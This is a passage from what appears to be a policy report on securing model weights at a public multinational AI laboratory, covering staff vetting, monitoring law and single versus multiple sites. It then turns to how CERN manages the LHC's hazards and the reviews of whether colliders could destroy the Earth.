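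Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say that companies may need government help to meet the SL5 threat. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a revised version of their screening rule, offers two options. The first is a formal partnership with a government, which gives the strongest assurance but may require new laws. The second is the five-level scheme, which works without a government, although information that only governments have would improve it greatly.

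A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with staff vetting among the ways agencies may support AI companies, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. California law gives job applicants the right to see certain background reports about them, but a company doesn't want to show a suspected spy what it knows. If the government did the investigation, it could keep the evidence and give the company only a recommendation. An honest applicant whom the government rejected by mistake would then have little chance of correcting the error.

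Government clearance adds information about people's pasts, but it can't reliably predict what they will do after years in the job. Edward Snowden held a top secret clearance when he leaked NSA documents.

### Clearing staff from many countries

A public laboratory belongs to governments, so it should be able to get their help with vetting more easily than a company could, although having many governments involved makes this harder.

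NATO and the EU already share secrets among people of many nationalities without running their own background investigations. A Portuguese official who needs to see secret NATO documents gets a clearance from Portugal, and the other members accept it. The EU's rules for its classified information work in much the same way. This arrangement makes sense because a person's home country usually has the best records on them. The EU also has agreements on protecting classified information with some non-members, including the United States and the United Kingdom.

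A laboratory could copy this system, but its members would first have to agree to treat a model's weights as classified information or create an equivalent category, because national authorities don't conduct background investigations for every employer that requests them. There is a precedent in research, as members of the European Space Agency signed an agreement on protecting classified information in 2002.

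Shared clearances depend on every member government vetting people honestly and competently. In 2009 an Estonian court convicted Herman Simm, a former head of security at the country's defence ministry, of passing secrets to Russia. Simm had been responsible for protecting NATO's classified information in Estonia. A member government could also deliberately clear its own spy. Shared clearances therefore protect a laboratory much better against outside states than against its own member states.

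The laboratory could let the host country or a joint panel make a second check, but home countries might refuse to hand over their files, and a host with a veto could use it to control who works there. An easier safeguard is to require that the two people who approve an operation on the weights come from different countries. A member country that had placed one spy would then also need to recruit someone from another country. This is one of the few ways a multinational staff makes theft harder, and it requires almost nothing extra once the laboratory has enough cleared people.

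Staff from countries outside these arrangements are harder to clear. China has no agreement with NATO or the EU on exchanging classified information, so a Chinese researcher could not rely on a clearance from home. The researcher might still qualify after years of residence in a member country, if that country could investigate enough of their past.

A laboratory that used an American model would also have to follow US export law, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. Just Security reports that the department lifted the order on 30 June, but only for those models. A similar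 order could immediately stop most of a multinational laboratory's staff from working, even if they all had clearances from NATO members.

### Discrimination and monitoring law in Europe

An EU employer generally can't prefer its own country's citizens to those of other member states. Governments may reserve some public posts for their nationals, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets this exception narrowly. In 1987 it ruled that ordinary research posts at Italy's National Research Council did not qualify. Employers can refuse someone on grounds of public security, but they should normally base the refusal on that person's conduct rather than their nationality. Citizens of countries outside the EU have weaker protection, so a laboratory in France could exclude American or Chinese applicants more easily than Hungarian ones.

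US arms export rules contain a possible model for judging individuals. According to Just Security, one provision lets employers screen foreign staff for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties. This screening still affects some nationalities more than others, because people tend to visit the countries they come from. But it lets applicants show that their own ties are harmless, and it also catches citizens of trusted countries who have suspicious ties.

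Monitoring is easier to justify than exclusion if the laboratory keeps it narrow. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had not adequately protected an employee whose company read his private messages on a work account. The Court said national courts should ask whether the employer gave notice, had a good reason and could have used a less intrusive method. Recording every command in the enclave that holds the model weights would probably pass this test if staff knew about it, but reading their private messages at home almost certainly would not.

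EU data protection law also restricts employers' use of criminal records, and German works councils have a say over technology that monitors staff. The AI Act forbids software that infers employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The United States has obstacles too. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether the monitoring they want is feasible in California and Illinois.

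The laboratory's legal form may matter more than its location. An organisation founded by treaty usually has immunity from the host country's courts and writes its own staff rules, so its member states could permit stricter vetting than a national employer is allowed to use. They would also have to create an appeals body, because employees could not rely on the ordinary courts.

### Researchers who stay away or stay silent

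Strict vetting shrinks the pool of people a laboratory can hire. As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a count that Just Security cites. AI Frontiers puts the share of top researchers who come from China at nearly half, and warns that investigators might be unable to complete checks on many of them. Other researchers could pass but would rather work for an employer that doesn't ask about their relatives or restrict their next job.

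Nevo replied in an interview with AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only small groups, because most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to the weights. This is a good answer for people who write software or test a model through queries, but a weaker one for researchers who study a model's internal computations, who are among those a public laboratory would most want to attract.

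The draft also undermines the reply, because it puts every desk on the protected network inside a Red Zone, which only people at SenL-5 may enter without an escort. Read literally, the draft requires a researcher who only sends questions to the model to have either the highest clearance or a permanent escort. The later version of the screening rule refers instead to unescorted access to the weight enclave, so the task force may be narrowing the requirement. If it isn't, the small group Nevo describes could grow to include most of the research staff.

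Vetting may also discourage dissent. The NIST guidance that the draft builds on lists "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues as possible warnings of insider crime. Evidence supports this, but a researcher who keeps objecting that an experiment is dangerous can look just as disgruntled. Staff who know that security officers read personnel files for signs of discontent may keep quiet, and the laboratory would then lose some of its best warnings about its own mistakes.

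Defenders of monitoring can reply that it should respond to what people do with the weights, not to their opinions. An attempt to copy a file at midnight is a much better reason to suspend someone than an angry memo. The NIST guidance also recommends involving lawyers to keep monitoring legal. But the same managers may receive both the security alerts and the complaints, so the laboratory needs a separate body to hear complaints and review any suspension that follows one.

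The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees who report many kinds of wrongdoing, but it does not change the rules on classified information. If member governments classified the model weights so that they could vet the staff, they might also make it a crime for an employee to explain publicly why a model was unsafe. The founding treaty could reduce this risk by naming an independent official who is cleared to see everything, and by letting any employee report a danger to that official without breaking secrecy rules.

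## One site or several

A laboratory has to provide shielding, guards and background checks at every site that holds a dangerous model's weights, which is a strong reason to keep all the weights at one site. But a single site can burn down, lose its power or fall under one government's control. The largest AI companies have also begun to train models across several sites, because they can't get enough electricity at one.

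### What one site saves

Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five employees, and every extra site needs its own posts, escorts, mantraps and shielded cabinets. A laboratory can design its cabinets and check its software once, then use both at every site, so those costs don't multiply.

Extra sites also give more people access to the weights. Suppose 20 people at each site have access, and the laboratory is 99.8% sure that each person will not leak the model. By Nevo's arithmetic, the chance that nobody leaks it is 96% with one site and 89% with three.

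A single site also avoids long-distance links. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains models across several buildings. Each chip stores only a piece of the weights and collects the other pieces as it needs them, including from other buildings, so the weights repeatedly cross the cables between buildings. Alternatively, each building can keep a full copy of the weights and send the others only gradients, which are its proposed changes to the weights. This reduces the traffic but leaves more complete copies to guard.

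### What several sites protect against

The strikes of 2026 showed that a few drones can close a data centre for months. A laboratory with a second site would keep some of its computing capacity unless the attacker hit both.

Companies that split their computing across several sites usually give power as the reason. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the US grid take over 55 months to process. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some places could readily support one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would "take some work". Smaller sites can use spare capacity near existing power plants, and a failure in one regional grid won't stop all of them.

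A multinational laboratory also has a political reason to spread across several sites. If its only site is in France, the French government can close it, seize it or decide who enters. With sites in three countries, no single host government can shut the laboratory down. But if each site holds a full copy of the model, any of the three governments can seize one.

The laboratory could instead give each site only some of the model's layers. No host would then have a working model, and a thief would have to steal from all three sites to get one. Engineers already divide layers among chips this way, using a technique called pipeline parallelism. The protection would last only if the laboratory never assembled the pieces in one place, even for a backup or a test. All three sites would also have to run at once, so any host could stop the work by switching its site off.

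### A worked example

Suppose each site with a full copy of the weights has a 5% chance of theft and a 10% chance of destruction each year, independently of the others. With n sites, the annual chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95^n, the chance of losing every copy is 0.10^n, and the chance of losing at least one site is 1 − 0.90^n.

These rates are only illustrative. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so nobody can calculate a real rate from past cases.

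The last column of the table assumes that training needs every site to be running.

| Arrangement | At least one theft | Every copy destroyed | Training interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Two sites | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Three sites | 14% | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three sites that one event could destroy together | 14% | 2.1% | 24% |
| Three sites with a divided security budget | 27% | 0.1% | 27% |
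| One site and an offline backup | 5.5% | 0.1% | 10% |

Using three sites instead of one nearly triples the annual risk of theft and cuts the risk of losing every copy a hundredfold. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 40% with one site and 79% with three. For a dangerous model, theft is worse than loss, because a laboratory can retrain a lost model but can't recover a stolen one.

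The risks at real sites are not independent. Ukraine, for example, hit three of Yandex's sites within four days. The fourth row assumes a 2% yearly chance of an event that destroys all three sites, while keeping the total risk at each one at 10%. The chance of losing all three rises about twentyfold. A fourth or fifth site would barely reduce the chance of losing every site, because nearly all of that risk comes from the shared event.

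For theft, shared weaknesses lower the combined risk if each site's own risk stays at 5%. If all three sites run the same software, a thief who finds a flaw in it can enter any of them, but needs to enter only one. If 3 percentage points of each site's 5% risk come from such flaws, the chance of at least one theft is about 9%, not 14%. However, the formula treats theft as random, whereas a real thief will look for the site with the weakest security, so one careless site could raise the total well above 14%.

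To keep the total risk of theft at 5%, the risk at each of the three sites would have to fall to 1.7%. A laboratory that splits a fixed security budget three ways is more likely to end up with weaker sites. The fifth row assumes that the risk of theft at each site doubles to 10%.

An offline backup is a better way to avoid losing the model. In the last row, the backup is an encrypted copy in a vault, with an assumed 0.5% chance of theft and 1% chance of destruction. The laboratory is then as unlikely to lose the model as it would be with three full sites, and its risk of theft rises by only half a percentage point. The low figures are plausible because a vault needs no network connection and hardly any staff. But a vault can't train anything, so after a fire the laboratory would still have its model but would have to wait for new chips.

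The 27% chance of interruption also depends on how the laboratory divides the work. If the surviving sites can continue without the others, the laboratory still has a 27% chance of losing at least a third of its computing capacity, but only a 0.1% chance of a complete stop.

### How far companies have spread training

Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that it's unclear how many there were or how far apart they were. Companies have published more about their recent work.

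| Company | What it trained | Distance | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, since Llama 4 | Its own models, on 100,000 GPUs in several buildings | Roughly 10 km, judging by the delay on the links | No figure |
| Nvidia, 2025 | A 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs | About 1,000 km | Under 4% of speed |
| Microsoft, since late 2025 | New models at its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites | About 1,100 km | No figure |
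| Google DeepMind, 2026 | A 12-billion-parameter model | Four US regions | 0.3 points of average accuracy in tests of the method |

The best evidence about distance comes from Nvidia, which trained the same model twice, first on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago and then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back, but the split run kept over 96% of the original speed because the chips could exchange some results while computing others. The test was small by frontier standards, and Nvidia has an interest in the result because it sells the equipment.

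Researchers at Corning, which sells optical fibre, are more cautious. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), they warn that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce the share of time GPUs spend working. Both findings can be right, because a delay has little effect until the chips run out of other work to do.

Meta has trained on far more chips over much shorter distances. Li and colleagues report that about 11% of the traffic in its runs passes between buildings. Meta now wants to use millions of GPUs in regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart, and the links between regions could have an eighth or less of the capacity the chips could use. In tests and simulations, dividing the work better made training up to 65% faster than with Meta's existing settings. A laboratory that spread its training across distant sites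 without redesigning its software could therefore lose much more than Nvidia's 4%.

Microsoft's two sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre to connect them and later sites.

Google DeepMind changed the training method so that sites need to communicate less. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes separate groups of chips, called learners, that each train a full copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program collects changes from whichever learners are ready, combines them and sends back an updated version piece by piece. If one learner fails, the others continue, and it catches up when it returns. A 12-billion-parameter model trained over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods.

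Google also simulated a run with frequent hardware failures. Eight learners spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 27% for ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports 58% for ordinary training that can drop broken chips and continue, which is the fairer baseline.

With this method, losing a site slows a run instead of stopping it, but every learner has a full copy of the weights. If a laboratory put eight learners at eight sites, each with a 5% risk of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 34%.

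Epoch AI worked out how a much larger run could operate across 23 sites next to existing gas power plants, with 10 gigawatts in total and linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each step would take about five seconds to compute and at most a quarter of a second to exchange the results, so a 100-day run would take no more than five extra days. The fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The study didn't consider security. At the rates in the worked example, 23 sites would have a 69% chance of at least one theft each year and a 91% chance of losing at least one site.

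Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get the power, because long-distance networks add points of failure and need permits from many authorities. It expects them to use several sites mainly for training runs above 10 gigawatts.

### Why the SL5 draft keeps each enclave in one facility

The SL5 draft lets the wider protected network cover several sites, but each weight enclave must be in a single facility, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly. Transfers that exceed the cap on outgoing data must travel on encrypted drives.

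Sites that train together can't work under such a cap, because they have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself. In the training run that Epoch AI imagined, neighbouring sites would send each other 72 trillion numbers every five seconds. Even a link of 2 gigabits per second, the slowest that Google used, carries 250 times as much data as a cap of 1 megabyte per second allows. At that speed, a thief could copy a 12-billion-parameter model in about a minute and a half.

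Encryption helps against someone who taps the cable, but the encrypting device may have a flaw, or an attacker may steal its keys. For ordinary links between protected sites, the draft requires two such devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even several in a row would stop a powerful state, and list this among the draft's main open questions. Governments and their contractors can use encryptors that the US National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the draft's minimum. A public laboratory might persuade its members to supply these or an equivalent, which would be an advantage over a private company.

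If the rule stays, training across several sites "may prove infeasible", according to the draft. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day. The main obstacle would be the delay. At five seconds a step, each site would take about 17,000 steps between deliveries, while the learners in Google's method exchange a piece of the model almost every step. Capacity would be less of a problem, at least for a modest model. One 10-terabyte drive a day averages 0.9 gigabits a second, slightly more than Google's method needed in a simulation with eight data centres.

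Thiergart and colleagues are considering reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Sites can generate practice attempts separately, so this kind of training needs less communication between them. Nobody has yet shown that it works with a day between updates.

The European Union may have to choose between security and shared training. *Future-Proofing EU AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the think tank The Future Society, recommends dedicating at least one gigafactory to work that needs SL4 or SL5 protection. It also suggests a fibre loop so that gigafactories could train models together, but a gigafactory that followed the SL5 draft could not send its model weights over it.

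Leaving one gigafactory out would be a serious loss of capacity, because all five planned gigafactories would together have only about a third of the capacity of Colossus 2. The Future Society estimates that the largest foreign site could have 50 times the capacity of a single gigafactory when the first gigafactories open in 2027 or 2028. Researchers at the secure site could still train smaller models without the other sites, or study larger ones delivered on encrypted drives.

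### Would one merged project be safer?

Governments could also reduce the number of organisations that develop frontier models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, should merge.

A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would have a larger security budget than any one company and probably closer help from the US government. It would also stop thieves who want a frontier model from targeting whichever company guards one least carefully.

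On the other hand, rivals would want the merged project's model more, and might attack sooner and with greater resources. Suppose three companies each face one serious theft attempt a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 14%. If a merger halved each attempt's chance of success, the merged project would face the same 14% risk with six attempts a year, double the original three. Nobody knows whether a merger would double the number of attempts, so Forethought considers the overall effect on theft unclear.

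The merged project might also be bigger than the three companies combined. If each company had 50 people with access to the weights and the merged project had 300, the chance of a leak would rise from 14% to 26%, assuming each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking them.

Earlier attacks are harder to assess. An early theft may do little damage because the models are still weak. But an SL5 building takes years to prepare, and if a merger made rivals speed up their own work, dangerous models could arrive before the building was ready.

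Forethought argues that the US government could provide or require strong security at several companies, so a merger isn't necessary. It admits that it has no special expertise here, and that its argument would be weaker if the government could protect one project but not several. Whether the government could protect several is probably the most important point in the dispute. Government help with vetting and encryption is already scarce. Some of this work, such as investigating staff, increases with the number of people who need clearance, so a merger would save little of it unless fewer people had access.

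Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal after a merger. Stopping weaker thieves could still be a large benefit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that theft by a rival superpower may be much less dangerous than the public release of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists could then use the model.

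Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitors with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and a small group could use its AI to seize control of a country. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should centralise the work, but warns that an insecure central project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. Its proposed safeguards include advance plans for military threats, stolen weights and attempts by insiders to seize power.

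If the companies carry on as before, a public laboratory would add a target without removing any, so it wouldn't bring the security benefits of a merger. When three companies each face a 5% risk of theft, adding a laboratory with the same risk raises the chance of at least one theft from 14% to about 19%.

### Choosing sites and organisations separately

One organisation can have many sites, as Microsoft does, and one site can serve many organisations, as Colossus 2 does.

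Using few sites limits the number of copies of the weights, guards and long-distance links needed, but the threat of drones and shortages of power are reasons to use several. The number of organisations is a separate question. The case for few is that it would remove the weakest developer and reduce the competition that tempts companies to neglect security. The main argument for several is that one group could otherwise gain too much power, a danger that opening a second site under the same director would not reduce.

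A single site can also have more than one controller. Sastry and colleagues list multiparty control among the possible ways to prevent risky training runs. The chips might start a large run only after several governments had each approved it with a separate key. This would stop the host from secretly starting its own run. It would help less if the host's police seized the building during an approved run, because the chips would already have decrypted the weights. Requiring fresh approval every few hours would reduce this risk, but any government could then stop the work by refusing.

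Some remedies for concentrated power would increase the number of sites. Forethought suggests limiting a merged project to initial training and safety tests, and letting several private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. If those companies received the weights, each would need the same protection as the project. They could instead work inside the project's enclave, but they could not serve the public from its air-gapped network.

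## How particle physics handles hazardous machines and catastrophic risk

CERN, the laboratory on the French-Swiss border near Geneva that gave the "CERN for AI" its name, runs dangerous machines, including the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the world's most powerful particle accelerator. It protects people from the LHC's ordinary hazards, such as radiation, through engineering and inspection. When people feared that the LHC could destroy the Earth, CERN responded with published arguments from physics.

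### Hazards inside the ring

The LHC sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel at almost the speed of light and collides them inside detectors. It first circulated beams in September 2008, and CERN switched it off in June 2026 for an upgrade that should finish in 2030.

At full energy each beam carries 362 million joules (Schmidt, Assmann and colleagues, *LHC Machine Protection*), about as much as a 400-tonne train moving at 150 kilometres an hour. The magnets that steer the beams store about 30 times as much, 11 billion joules, and CERN cools them to 1.9 degrees above absolute zero with 120 tonnes of helium (Uythoven, 2010, in *The Large Hadron Collider*). Liquid helium expands several hundredfold as it warms and turns to gas, so a large leak can drive the air out of a tunnel.

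Beam particles produce radiation when they strike matter. CERN's *Ionising Radiation* reports that the laboratory's neighbours received less than 0.01 millisieverts in 2024. The legal limit is 1 millisievert a year, and natural sources give people about 3. Most of CERN's radiation workers recorded no dose.

### Keeping people away from the beam

The basic safety rule is that people and beams must never be in the tunnel at the same time. *Access Safety Systems*, by Ladzinski, Delamare and colleagues, describes how CERN enforces it. The LHC has 40 entry booths for people and 29 for equipment, and 203 doors divide the underground areas into 82 sectors.

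After a long shutdown, staff search every sector to make sure nobody is left inside. During a short stop, each technician takes a token on the way in, and the beam cannot start until every token is back in place. The entry booths work like the mantraps in the draft SL5 standard, and a scanner in each compares the person's iris with the badge.

If someone forces their way in while the beam is running, the system has one to two seconds to stop the beam, according to Ladzinski (2018). It can do this through programmable controllers or through a separate electrical loop of relays. The loop has no software, so a programming error can't disable both.

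CERN's engineers do not approve their own work on the access system. Contractors build it, outside consultants assess it, and a safety officer tests it independently before allowing any beam. In about three years of operation, the system stopped the beam unnecessarily only once and never put anyone in danger. But false alarms while the beam was off cancelled the record of earlier searches, so staff had to repeat the searches.

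### Stopping the beam in time

Engineers design the rest of the protection by listing what could send the beam off course and working out how quickly each fault would cause damage. Schmidt, in *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines*, gives the example of a power failure in certain magnets near the experiments, which would shift the beam noticeably within 0.7 milliseconds. Without protection, the beam would destroy the blocks that normally catch stray particles. The machine therefore has to detect the fault and remove the beam in less than a millisecond, far too fast for a human operator.

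More than 3,600 monitors around the ring look for stray particles. If any of them detects too many, fast magnets push the whole beam out of the ring and along a channel about 700 metres long, into a block built to absorb it. After detecting a fault, a system of this kind needs up to three turns of the beam to remove it (Nie, Schmidt and Wollmann, 2018). At 90 microseconds a turn, that is about a quarter of a millisecond.

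The system is also fail-safe, meaning a fault in the protection stops the machine instead of leaving it unprotected. If someone unplugs the cable that triggers the beam dump, the magnets fire. Schmidt recommends keeping critical functions away from complex software and the general computer network, and preventing remote changes to the most important settings. Operators sometimes have to switch off an interlock, an automatic block on unsafe operation, to run a test. The LHC allows this for some interlocks, but only with a beam too weak to cause damage.

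Automatic systems can still act on bad information. In March 2011 a faulty monitor showed the beam in the wrong place. The steering system kept moving the beam to correct this nonexistent error until the machine lost the beam. Schmidt suggests a software interlock that reads the strengths of the steering magnets, which show the false correction building up even when the position monitor does not.

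### Oversight by two governments

The tunnel crosses the border between France and Switzerland, and according to a CERN paper, the two countries for years applied different rules to their own parts of what was technically one machine. In November 2010 they signed a joint agreement with CERN, which took effect in September 2011. The agreement gave both governments a common legal basis for overseeing all of CERN's present and future installations, according to *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), from the French nuclear regulator, ASN.

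CERN runs 131 environmental monitoring stations and reports every quarter to the French and Swiss governments. Authorities from both countries also place their own instruments on the site, so they don't have to trust CERN's measurements. This is a useful precedent for a public AI laboratory founded by treaty, because it shows that a treaty organisation can accept outside inspectors despite its special legal status.

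The agreement covers nuclear safety and radiation. CERN's own management commissioned the reviews of whether collisions could destroy the Earth.

### The accident of September 2008

On 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beams, engineers were testing the magnets in the last of the ring's eight sectors when a fault occurred. CERN (2008) published an account of the fault four weeks later.

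The current had reached about 9,000 amperes when a faulty joint between two magnets developed electrical resistance. In less than a second the voltage across the fault rose to 1 volt, enough to produce 9 kilowatts of heat. The power supply shut down and the protection system began to drain energy from the magnets, as designed. But within a second an electric arc formed and burned through the wall of the helium vessel. Helium poured into the vacuum that insulates the magnets. Relief valves opened but could not release it fast enough, and the pressure tore some of the magnets' supports from the concrete floor.

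Nobody was hurt. In October CERN expected to repair up to 29 magnets, but by December it had decided to remove 53, according to its *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008). Soot had also spread through parts of the beam pipes. The arc destroyed the faulty joint, so the exact cause will never be certain, though engineers produced similar defects in the laboratory by deliberately making joints badly.

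CERN's first account stated that the safety systems had "performed as expected". The December report added that the relief valves had been designed for smaller leaks and called the accident "beyond design". Both statements can be true, because the valves met a specification that underestimated the worst case.

Tests that CERN developed after the accident found two more suspicious joints elsewhere in the ring, both inside magnets that had passed every earlier test at full performance. CERN added about 2,000 crates of electronics and 160 kilometres of cable to detect bad joints early. It also strengthened some of the magnets' anchors and planned to enlarge the relief openings 40-fold, enough for a leak twice as large as the one in 2008. Beams returned in November 2009, 14 months after the accident.

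### Three imagined catastrophes

The possibility of a collider destroying the Earth became a public issue in 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State prepared to open its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Frank Wilczek, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called one such disaster "not plausible", but his comments set off a surge of media inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

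There were three main scenarios:

- A collision might create a tiny black hole, which would sink into the Earth and grow by swallowing matter.
- A collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary atoms. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract atomic nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, until nothing else was left.
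- Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. A collision might then start a bubble of lower-energy space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Physicists call this vacuum decay.

Brookhaven's director asked Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek to review these scenarios. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), they concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" all of them, and saw no reason to delay RHIC. They paid most attention to strangelets, because RHIC would collide whole gold nuclei about 200 billion times in ten years. They also thought that older, lower-energy machines had been more likely to produce a dangerous event, though the chance was immeasurably small in either case.

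CERN commissioned its own safety reviews in 2003 and 2008. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) found no danger from the LHC, mainly because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years without causing a catastrophe.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly protons and other atomic nuclei. When one hits an atom in the atmosphere, the collision resembles those in the LHC.

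The LHC was designed to collide protons of 7 trillion electronvolts (7 TeV) each, so every head-on collision has 14 TeV available to make new particles. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy available for new particles is about √(2Em), where E is the energy of the cosmic ray and m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, 0.94 billion electronvolts. A cosmic ray therefore needs about 10^17 electronvolts to match the LHC. Astronomers have observed cosmic rays with a thousand times that energy.

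Ellis and colleagues then estimated the number of collisions. About 5 × 10^-14 cosmic rays of at least this energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^18 square centimetres, so roughly 250,000 arrive every second. Over 4.5 billion years, this adds up to more than 3 × 10^22 collisions.

The LHC's two main detectors were each expected to record about 10^17 collisions over the machine's planned lifetime. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and those hitting larger astronomical bodies have produced many more.

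| Target | Equivalent number of LHC programmes so far |
|---|---|
| The Earth | 100,000 |
| The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area | 1 billion |
| All the stars in the visible Universe, about 10^22 | 10^31 |

Planets and stars still exist, and none of these collisions has had any visible large-scale effect. The argument is especially strong for vacuum decay, because a single bubble would keep expanding. If cosmic rays could start one, bubbles would have destroyed large parts of the visible Universe billions of years ago.

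For strangelets, the best comparison is the Moon. It has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays that include iron nuclei have been hitting the iron in its surface for billions of years without destroying it. Ellis and colleagues also argue that strangelets would hardly ever form in a collider, because they would break apart at tens of billions of degrees and collisions of heavy nuclei exceed a trillion.

### Why slow black holes needed a separate answer

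The cosmic-ray argument has a gap. The LHC's two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so some of the particles they create move slowly. A black hole created this way might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to capture it. One created by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the planet, in which case the Earth's survival would not show that slow black holes are harmless.

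Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, tried to close this gap. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes lose energy as radiation, and a tiny one made by the LHC should vanish in about 10^-27 seconds. Nobody has observed this radiation directly, so Giddings and Mangano assumed for their analysis that the prediction was wrong.

In that case, most of the black holes would carry an electric charge, because the particles that form them do. Charged objects lose energy as they pass through matter. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both should therefore have accumulated many black holes produced by cosmic rays, and both have survived.

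The remaining danger is a black hole that is both stable and uncharged. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allows one, but studied the possibility anyway. The LHC could make black holes only if space had extra dimensions that made gravity much stronger over tiny distances. How fast a black hole grew would depend on how far this stronger gravity reached.

- If it reached less than 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
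- If it reached more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have destroyed certain very dense stars. White dwarfs, the collapsed remains of ordinary stars, are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. It would then consume the star much sooner than it could consume the Earth, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano also made pessimistic assumptions throughout, using the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. They found evidence from neutron stars, which are denser still, but relied on it less because the stars' strong magnetic fields deflect many cosmic rays.

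### Who judged the risk, and by what standard

Brookhaven's director chose the four physicists on its panel. Four of the five members of CERN's 2008 group worked at CERN, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the black hole study the group relied on most. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* adds that delaying RHIC could have helped CERN, a rival. None of this shows that the reviewers were wrong, and few people outside the field could have checked the calculations, but a panel whose members would lose from a delay is a poor judge of whether to delay.

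The arguments also changed while the conclusion stayed the same. In 1999 Wilczek argued that existing colliders could not make black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. CERN's 2003 review accepted that the LHC might make black holes and relied on the argument that they would decay rapidly. Johnson (2009) points out in *The Black Hole Case* that the 2008 review relied instead on an argument from cosmic rays. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which examined the 2008 review, described this as adding further layers of safety. That is fair, because the argument from rapid decay still had wide support among physicists. But anyone who had treated the earlier arguments as certain would have been overconfident.

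Publication did allow outsiders to look for mistakes. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) found several ways the cosmic-ray evidence could fail to rule out dangerous strangelets, though the theoretical arguments against them still stood. The paper appeared in September 2000, a few months after RHIC's first collisions.

Kent also asked how small a risk of catastrophe must be to be acceptable. One study used in RHIC's defence put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year. Over ten years, with 6 billion people alive, that limit allows for up to 120 expected deaths. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), Kent calculated that matching existing radiation standards would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 10^15 per year, even if future generations were ignored. The true risk may have been zero,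 but Kent argued that an upper limit of 2 in a billion could not by itself justify running the machine, and that physicists had no special authority to decide what risk everyone else should bear.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

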